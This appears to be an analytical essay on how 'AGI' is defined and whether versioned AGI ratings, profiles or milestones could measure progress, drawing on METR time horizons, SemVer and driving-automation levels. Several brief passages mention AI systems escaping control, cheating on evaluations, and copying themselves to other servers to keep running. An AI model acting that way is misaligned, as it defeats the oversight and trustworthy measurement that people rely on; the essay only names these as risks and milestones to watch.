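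Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. According to Huxiu's essay, he also wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, congratulated the company, and added that another 400,000 were about to come online. The essay remarks that it is odd to place a statement about how far humanity has come between figures about computing power.

Gary Marcus answered within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He was right that Huang gave no definition. His complaint about evidence applies more to Huang's post than to Astra, because public results for the model already existed and Huang didn't connect them to a standard. The question is scientific only once someone has chosen a standard. Huang can't make a model competent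 by announcing it, but if enough people copied his usage, "AGI" would eventually mean roughly what he meant by it.

### Is it only a marketing term?

Siegler, a technology columnist, agrees with Altman's description. He thinks Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it has become, and that the company now loses nothing by using it to its advantage. The timing supports his view. While the October terms applied, a formal declaration would have gone to a panel, which might have rejected it. By September 2026, an executive could say that AGI had arrived without anyone having to examine the claim. Such a claim is weak evidence that AGI exists, because the company risks nothing by making it and it helps sell the product.

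The end of the clause also made OpenAI's statements a little more trustworthy. Declaring AGI in 2025 could have saved the company billions in payments, and sceptics would have had good reason to suspect that motive. In 2026 the company no longer had that motive, although it still wanted to promote a new model.

A term can still have factual content when companies use it to sell things. "Waterproof" helps sell watches, and anyone can check it by putting the watch in water to a stated depth. "AGI" differs because nobody has agreed on the threshold a system must meet. If OpenAI had said that Astra was AGI by the charter's definition, critics could have asked for the human comparisons missing from its results. Brockman instead called AGI a spiritual concept, which made that request seem irrelevant.

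Nearly everyone in this dispute has something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips, OpenAI sells the model, and Forrester, which agrees that AGI is here, ends its article by inviting clients to book a guidance session. Marcus has built much of his reputation on doubting such announcements, and his bet with Brundage gives him a stake in AI's failures. These interests are good reasons to ask for evidence, but they can't settle who is right. In 2025 Nadella and Altman disagreed about how near AGI was, and each held the opinion that suited his interests. On any one definition, at least one of them was right even though he had a motive for his view.

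### What the word promises

On another reading, the term "AGI" serves a purpose because people have made promises that depend on it, and a use of the term can be right or wrong for that purpose. This goes further than the general point that disputes over usage can matter, because we can check each use against the purpose.

The clearest example is a plan that OpenAI seems never to have carried out. According to Futurism, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is valuable, but it is a small part of all paid work. If the agent could do nothing else, the declaration would have been wrong by the contract's definition, and a panel could have said so without deciding what general intelligence is.

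Other purposes call for other definitions. A profit test is sensible if investors want to know when they have received their full return, and it doesn't matter that a narrow product might pass it. Profit is a poor guide if the purpose is to prevent one company from holding dangerous power, because a system that could take over a power grid might never earn anything. Rebecca Johnson objects in Information Age that the charter's definition favours economic productivity over care, responsibility and ethical judgement, and asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. Her objection is strong against the charter as an account of intelligence, but much weaker against the contract, which was meant to divide money.

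The promise in OpenAI's mission still applies. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to pursue a stated purpose as well as profit, and gives that purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. If Brockman is right that AGI is already here, we can ask whether it benefits all of humanity today, and who is missing out. If he is wrong, the company can answer that the time hasn't come. Calling AGI a "mission concept", as he does, therefore gives the word more weight than calling it a "spiritual concept". But the mission, unlike the old contract with Microsoft, doesn't specify what has to happen when AGI arrives, so a declaration creates no particular duty that an outsider could point to.

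People also use the label to decide how to prepare. Forrester tells companies to write "competent AGI" on the whiteboard instead of "frontier model" and see whether it changes their next planning meeting. It might, since a new name can make people reconsider old assumptions. But a firm deciding whether to let Astra pay its suppliers needs to know how often the model pays the wrong one, which it can't learn from either name. Siegler worries that declaring AGI makes people expect the world to change overnight, so they may dismiss real progress when their computers still can't arrange a parent's trip home from the airport. He thinks it matters more that earlier models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, which is true whether or not Astra is called AGI.

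Huxiu's essay gives two cases against waiting for AGI before regulating. Banks, hospitals and government offices might become unable to work without an AI system that has never passed any accepted test of AGI. Another system might pass every test in a laboratory but affect hardly anyone because no organisation has adopted it. A law that applied only to AGI would not cover the first system but would burden the second. The essay may understate the danger from the second, since a laboratory model could be stolen or escape control, but it is right that dependence on a system and its ability are different things to regulate.

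It also reports a practical difficulty with attaching rules to a named model. In August 2026 OpenAI discovered that one safety evaluation of its GPT-Live product had used a different configuration from the one released. When OpenAI reran the tests, some results changed by statistically significant amounts, though the name was the same. A regulator that certified a model as AGI, or as falling short of it, would have to specify the configuration and repeat the tests whenever the configuration changed.

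Dropping the term "AGI" doesn't guarantee clarity. The Decoder reports that Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They put off saying what would count as one until then, preferring this to seeking a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone. "Autonomous AI researcher" is a better target than "AGI" because it names a job. But a company that defines the job after seeing what its model can do has nearly as much freedom to claim success as it had with "AGI". If OpenAI published the test beforehand, including which research the system must do and how much help it may have, people could judge in March 2028 whether it had succeeded.

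## How AGI version numbers could be set, and the problems they meet

Anyone setting AGI version numbers would publish the tests first and then judge systems against them, as OpenAI could do for its "autonomous AI researcher". No author seems to have proposed a scheme with an AGI 0.0 and an AGI 1.0, though someone may have mentioned the numbers in passing. *AGI is Here* has a similar idea in "minimum viable AGI", a phrase adapted from the software industry's "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product worth releasing.

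*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* is closer in form, because it tracks progress as a percentage. But its endpoint can shift, because the web page defines AGI first as a machine that performs at the level of the median human, and then as one that understands the world at least as well as any human in practically every field. A machine could complete the countdown under the first definition and still be far from completing it under the second.

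### What version numbers mean in software

Many developers follow SemVer's *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0*, a set of rules first written by Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub. A version has three whole numbers, as in 3.1.0. They describe changes to a product's public interface, meaning the commands that other programs can rely on:

- Below 1.0.0, the developer may change anything at any time.
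- At 1.0.0, the developer declares an interface, and later numbers describe changes to it.
- The first number goes up when a change could break programs that use the interface.
- The second goes up when the developer adds something without breaking anything.
- The third goes up for repairs.

Suppose a program called Firetruck needs a feature that first appeared in version 3.1.0 of another program, Ladder. Firetruck's developers can accept any version of Ladder from 3.1.0 up to, but not including, 4.0.0, because no version in that range should break what they rely on.

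A declared interface suits AI quite well. AGI 1.0 would need a published list of abilities that users could count on, while users of a lower version would have no such guarantee. SemVer also forbids developers from changing a version after release. Under the same rule, an AI rating would apply to one exact configuration, and a company that changed the configuration would need a new rating.

Much of the rest of SemVer doesn't suit AGI. SemVer numbers don't compare different products, so Ladder 3.1.0 isn't necessarily better than Firetruck 2.0.0, whereas an AGI number would have to put models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one scale. A higher number also doesn't always mean a more capable version of the same product, since Ladder 4.0.0 might do less than Ladder 3.9.0. If a new model proved harder theorems than the old one but formatted its answers differently, it could break a firm's software.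 SemVer would then require a new first number because of the formatting change, which would hardly matter to someone measuring intelligence.

The numbers after the point are also counters, not decimals, so version 1.10.0 comes after 1.9.0, and 0.5.0 isn't halfway to 1.0.0. But most people would read "AGI 0.5" as halfway to AGI.

Under SemVer's guidance, software used in production should probably already be numbered 1.0.0. Firms have used language models in production for years, so by this standard AI passed 1.0 long ago. The standard makes sense for software because developers use 1.0.0 to promise stability to people who depend on their product, but it doesn't measure intelligence.

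Some developers are reluctant to make that promise, and Pantheon's *Don't Fear the 1.0* encourages them to overcome their reluctance. AI companies would instead be tempted to claim "AGI 1.0", because it would be excellent publicity and require nothing of them. The number would be more trustworthy if claiming it brought duties, such as letting outsiders repeat the tests and keeping the rated version available.

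### What existing stages teach

Several schemes already divide progress into stages:

| Scheme | Stages | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organisations | The kind of work a system can do |
| Shane Legg's terms | Minimal AGI, full AGI | Typical or exceptional human ability |
| Forrester's stages | Competent, independent, strategic, perhaps superintelligent | Mainly how much supervision a system needs |
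| Driving automation | Levels 0 to 5 | Who has to drive or watch the road, and where |
| ARC-AGI | 1, 2, 3 | The edition of the test |

Bloomberg reported OpenAI's five levels in July 2024, when the company placed itself at the first level and thought it was close to the second. The levels are ordered as if AI will learn to act reliably before it invents things, but progress hasn't quite followed that order. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an internal model's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which sounds like the work of a level 4 innovator. Yet Astra scored only 41.4% on a test of office processes, which are ordinary work for a level 3 agent.

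Legg's terms have a similar problem. A minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. A full AGI can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks, including those that only exceptional people manage, such as devising a new theory in physics. These could become AGI 1.0 and AGI 2.0, so that reaching 1.0 would not require an exceptional achievement such as winning a Pulitzer Prize. But a system with uneven abilities may manage some exceptional tasks before it can do all the typical ones. The scheme would therefore need a rule that 2.0 includes everything in 1.0, and a way to record achievements that come early.

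Forrester expected its first stage to arrive between 2026 and 2030 and judges that it arrived in 2026. Yet it calls collaboration the "thin leg" of its three criteria, because models don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to someone's preferences over months. The article doesn't specify how well a system must collaborate to pass, so two analysts using the same criteria could reach opposite verdicts.

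The driving levels come from J3016, a standard published by the engineering organisation SAE International. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within its set conditions, such as the streets of one city, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could. The levels classify what the human has to do rather than how well the car drives, so an excellent Level 2 system might handle more roads than a restricted Level 3 one.

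The boundaries between levels are useful because each changes what the person in the car may safely do, but they also encourage exaggeration. Car makers wanted credit for better driver assistance without taking on the responsibilities of Level 3, so some began to advertise "Level 2+", which isn't in the standard. AI developers would probably invent similar labels just below any important AGI version number.

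The 3 in ARC-AGI-3 identifies a test, and a system that scores 99.9% on it isn't "AGI 3". ARC Prize can therefore publish a harder edition without changing any old score. Software's version-numbering rules seem to fit a test better than a system, because a test is a product that its makers revise on purpose.

### Ranking systems by human working time

Richard Ngo, who has worked on AI at DeepMind and OpenAI, proposed a scale based on time. A system is a *t*-AGI if it does better than most experts at the majority of cognitive tasks when each expert gets time *t*. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* quotes his reason, which is that he prefers "a continuous spectrum" to a yes-or-no threshold. His examples include:

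| Time *t* | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise an object; tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short passage; look up a fact |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam; write a short article; diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal; review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Found a start-up; supervise a large project |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

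He stops at a year because he thinks longer projects can almost always be split into shorter ones. This is debatable, since in mathematics the hard part is often finding the right way to split up a problem.

A one-second AGI could easily be called AGI 0.1 and a one-year AGI called AGI 1.0. An employer could use the scale to judge roughly how large a job to hand over, which an average of test scores doesn't show. But nobody has measured *t* across most cognitive work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the closest measure, METR's time horizon. Like Ngo's scale, it measures tasks by how long they take humans, but it mostly covers software tasks. At a 50% success rate, the time horizon was about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and twelve for Claude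 Opus 4.6.

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon roughly five to ten times shorter in two reported cases. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Huxiu's essay gives a bigger drop for Astra, from 12 hours to 70 minutes, but 12 hours is also METR's figure for Opus 4.6, so the essay may have credited Astra with an older model's results.

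METR's method lets us estimate what would happen at still higher rates. It assumes that the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* follows the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* determines how quickly success falls off. GPT-5's two figures imply that *k* is about 0.8, and the rest follows:

| Success rate required | GPT-5's horizon | Source |
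|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | About 9 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About half a minute | Calculated from the curve |

A person using Ngo's scale could therefore call the same model a two-hour system or a thirty-second one. The calculated figures are very rough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

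The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model that succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks may therefore do little better on 5-minute ones.

These results don't make Opus 4.6 a "12-hour AGI". METR warns that a horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long a model can work alone. It also expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Its human testers are new to each task, like freelancers, so a regular employee might do a "two-hour" task much faster. A true *t*-AGI rating would require timing experts in law, teaching, design and many other fields.

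### Which system gets the number

A version number could apply to a model, to a model with its harness, or to AI as a whole. Astra received two scores on the same games, so a number for the model alone would be hard to interpret. A rating should therefore specify the model, the harness, the tools and the budget.

That still leaves the choice of harness. *Defining AI Agents* describes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents through one common harness on nine benchmarks, partly because other evaluations don't account for differences in what agents cost to run. METR instead tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and then runs the real test. Since a common harness makes the comparison fairer and a tailored one better shows what the model can do, a standard could require both results and base the version number on one of them.

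Rating the whole field is riskier, because different systems may supply different abilities. Imagine ten systems, each of which scores 1.2 in its own domain and 0.1 in the other nine, where 1 is an adult's score. Together they beat an adult in every domain. But if no domain can count for more than 1, each system averages only

(1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.19

so none of them is general. AGI Society makes the same distinction between Astra and OpenAI's internal model. "The field has reached AGI 0.8" should therefore mean that some single system has reached it. A product that combined all ten specialists could count as a single system if it chose the right one for each task without help.

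### What 0.0 and 1.0 would mean

If the number is a score, 0.0 means a system has none of the abilities on the list. If it counts stages, 0.0 might mark the first system that would attempt almost any task in words, which by Sloan's dating was GPT-3 in 2020. The score seems better, because a chess program would then be near zero however well it plays.

A score of zero in a domain would still need careful wording, because a system that earns no points on a particular test may have a little of the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4 no points for on-the-spot reasoning, although it could solve some simple puzzles.

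AGI 1.0 has to promise something more definite. Its definition should specify:

- the people whose performance counts as 1, such as a sample of adults or of trained workers
- the domains, and the tasks within them
- how often the system may fail
- how long the tasks are, and how much help and money the system may use

People fail at tasks too, so a fairer standard than a fixed success rate such as 99% would require the system to fail no more often than the reference group on the same tasks, with a stricter limit where mistakes are dangerous. METR bases its human times on successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that taking people's failures into account raises models' horizons by 28–47%.

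Users may also learn less than they expect from a version number that promises certain test scores. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its Capabilities Index. If version 1.0 is supposed to mean that a system can do a job, some of the tests have to include the actual work of that job.

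### How to combine the scores

Suppose that a standard has ten domains and sets an adult's score at 1 in each. System A scores 1.2 in nine domains and 0.1 in the tenth, which might be long-term memory. System B scores 0.8 in all ten. Here are five ways to turn each profile into one number:

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked higher | Does A reach 1.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.09 | 0.8 | A | Yes |
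| Average, with each score capped at 1 | 0.91 | 0.8 | A | No |
| Share of domains at adult level | 0.9 | 0 | A | No |
| Geometric mean, with each score capped at 1 | 0.79 | 0.8 | B | No |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.8 | B | No |

(A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score pulls it down a long way.)

Whether A is AGI 1.0 and which system has the higher number both depend on the rule. What the systems can do is already given in the table, so neither question is about that.

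The plain average is the easiest to reject because it lets extra skill in one domain make up for having none in another. A program that scored 10 in one domain and zero in the other nine would get 1.0, although it would be about as narrow as a program can be.

Under each of the other four rules, a system reaches 1.0 only if it scores at least 1 in every domain. People who disagree about which of these rules to use could therefore agree on what AGI 1.0 is, and would disagree only about how to rank the systems below it. The right ranking depends on what someone wants to know. A firm that can give the memory work to a person would prefer A, while one that needs a single system to handle everything might prefer B, or neither.

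If the minimum score set the version number, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both be AGI 0.0 because both scored zero for storing memories, even though GPT-5's total was more than twice as high. A capped average would rate them 0.27 and 0.57. A standard could use the capped average as the version number and print the lowest score next to it, so system A would be "0.91, lowest 0.1".

Requiring adult level in every domain can also set a standard for AGI 1.0 that most people would fail. If 1 is the median adult's score, half of adults fall below it in any given domain, and more than half fall below it in at least one of the ten. Setting 1 at a score that nine adults in ten reach would be more reasonable.

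Errors in the tests make the problem worse. A system whose true score is exactly 1 has about an even chance of falling just short on any one test. If the errors are independent, its chance of passing all ten is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or one in a thousand. The standard would need a margin for error or a right to retake a test, and it should fix these before anyone applies.

### How large a step is

A capped average rises by the same amount for each tenth of a point gained in any domain. If system A's memory improved from 0.1 to 1, its number would rise only from 0.91 to 1.0, yet this might take longer than all its earlier progress. "AGI 0.91" would be very misleading about how close the system was to 1.0.

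Using time instead of points doesn't make the steps equal. Fithian found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. We could rescale the numbers by difficulty for AI, but a new training method might change what is difficult.

It seems better to treat the numbers as names for ordered stages, without requiring equal steps between them. The stages should be neither too coarse nor too fine. Todd points out that even the 2025 update of Levels of AGI put the best systems at "emerging", where ChatGPT had been in 2023. That scale is too coarse to track two years of rapid progress. If testing the same system twice can change its score by 0.05, the difference between 0.83 and 0.85 is too small to be meaningful, so one decimal place is probably enough.

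Each stage could also have a sentence explaining what is new. "AGI 0.7: remembers a client's instructions for a month" is much more informative than "AGI 0.7".

### Who assigns numbers, and what happens when the tests change

Software developers can number their own products because a misleading number mostly annoys their own users. AI companies would have too much to gain from a high AGI version number to set their own. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on an independent panel, then dropped it. The panel would have addressed this conflict of interest, but no outsider knew what definition of AGI it would use.

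An outside tester would need time and money. METR runs each model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all, and people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. This usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR doesn't cover every release, and its list of recent models without a result included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. A single official tester would leave many systems unrated. Instead, one body could write the standard and keep some tasks secret, while several organisations do the testing and check samples of one another's work.

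Whoever sets the version numbers will have to revise the tests, because models improve and questions leak. This can affect old results. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a new set of tasks, but METR didn't retest any model from before 2023 on them, so to show the trend since 2019 it had to join old figures for the early models to new ones for the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) later explained that fixing a mistake in the analysis had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones. If version numbers had depended on those horizons, a model could have lost its number because of the correction, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

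ErnestScribbler shows which results are most at risk. Reasonable changes to the analysis moved the doubling time, which is how fast horizons grow, by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, that is worth

log₂(2.3) × 196 ≈ 236 days

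Our estimate of when AI reached a fixed horizon could therefore be off by about eight months, even if we had the growth rate right.

The rules from software are useful if they apply to the standard. The third number could go up when its authors repair a faulty question. The second could go up when they add tests for stages that no system has reached, since these can't affect existing ratings. The first would go up for any change that could affect an existing rating. A rating would then read "AGI 0.9 under standard 2.1", and the same system might be AGI 0.8 under standard 3.0. Both ratings would stay on the record. But if a rating depended on an outright mistake, the testers should correct the rating and publish the reason.

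### Does numbering only move the argument?

A sceptic will say that people who now argue about whether AGI exists would instead argue about whether a system is AGI 0.9 or AGI 1.0. The label "Level 2+" is a good reason to take this objection seriously. Companies would want the higher number, and critics would look for reasons to reject it.

The arguments would at least be easier to settle. If system A's makers claimed 1.0 under a capped average, the dispute would be about its score of 0.1 for memory, and anyone with access could repeat that test. At present the makers can say that memory was never part of AGI, and there is no rule to prove them wrong.

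A standard wouldn't end the disagreement about what AGI means, because people would have the same disagreement while writing it. That is a better time to have it if they don't yet know which systems will benefit. But they already know that models are strong in mathematics and weak at remembering, so a vote for the plain average would be close to a vote for announcing AGI soon. Groups that disliked the result could also publish rival standards, which would make "AGI 1.0" as ambiguous as "AGI".

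Some people would reject any number below 1.0 as irrelevant. One commenter on *AGI is Here* argues that AGI can't have exceptions, since a system that does some things as well as a human but not others is what we mean by narrow AI. Another replies that if only a few unimportant failures remained, people would be tempted to call the system AGI anyway. With version numbers, these two would still disagree about the word "AGI", but both could accept that a system was at 0.9 and look at what it still failed to do.

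Published criteria also can't make the measurements more precise. Suppose version 1.0 required a 50% horizon of eight hours, a working day. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours would pass, but Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true figure might be well below eight. The standard could instead require the lower end of the interval to reach eight hours, but then Opus 4.6 would fail unless better data raised that lower end.

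That wouldn't help with much longer tasks, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR says it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities they track "are getting harder to measure". If version 1.0 meant a month of reliable work, nobody could test that properly yet.

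Whether numbering lowers the stakes depends on what consequences people attach to the numbers. If a law applied in full at 1.0 and not at all at 0.9, a company near the boundary would have as much reason to fight as OpenAI had under its old contract. If instead each tenth above 0.5 brought a fifth of the duties, a mistake of one step would matter much less. The scheme can't ensure that duties are phased in this way, since legislators and companies would decide how to use it.

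### A number, a profile or a milestone

A profile keeps scores separate, which avoids the problem of combining them. *Defining AI Agents* does this for the word "agent", which is nearly as disputed as "AGI". It treats being an agent as a matter of degree in five respects: interacting with an environment, learning, autonomy, pursuing goals and staying consistent over time. A system can then be described as highly autonomous but poor at learning, without anyone having to decide whether it is "really" an agent.

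Real models show what a single number leaves out. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives these scores on versions of Epoch AI's index:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Someone who chose a model for writing software by its overall score would pick the wrong one. But profiles often can't be used to rank two systems. If system A is better than B in nine domains and worse in one, we can't tell from their profiles whether A is more general. If a standard provided only profiles, journalists would probably average the scores using whatever weights they liked. Publishing an official number with the profile would at least make the weights explicit.

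Named milestones drop the scale altogether. One commenter on *AGI is Here* prefers to watch for four kinds of AI:

- a model that can copy itself to another server and earn enough money to keep running
- a remote worker that can take over most white-collar work at a junior level
- a junior AI researcher good enough for a leading lab to employ
- a group of AIs that could cause as much trouble as a criminal organisation

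Each milestone matters for a clear reason, and a newspaper could report it without explaining an aggregation rule. Toner quotes Cotra's complaint that phrases like "cognitive tasks" make "people's eyes glaze over", a problem that a concrete milestone, such as a model paying its own bills, avoids. Milestones can still be vague, because we would have to decide which white-collar jobs count, how much supervision a junior worker gets, and whether a model has survived alone if a human helped by renting the server.

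They also show little of the progress made along the way. A model that can do a tenth of a junior researcher's job and one that can do nine-tenths have both not reached the milestone. Another commenter recommends showing people where AI was three years ago, last year and last month. He thinks the comparison is alarming whether or not they agree about AGI. A series of dated profiles would show this well, and so would version numbers if the standard stayed the same.

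The best choice depends partly on whether someone has to act at a particular point. The same discussion repeats the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to friends walking up a mountain into a cloud. It may not matter exactly when they entered it, except that at some point they should rope themselves together. If the "rope" is a security rule for models that can copy themselves, it should depend on that ability rather than on the version number, because System A might be able to copy itself at version 0.91 while a system with a higher number could not.
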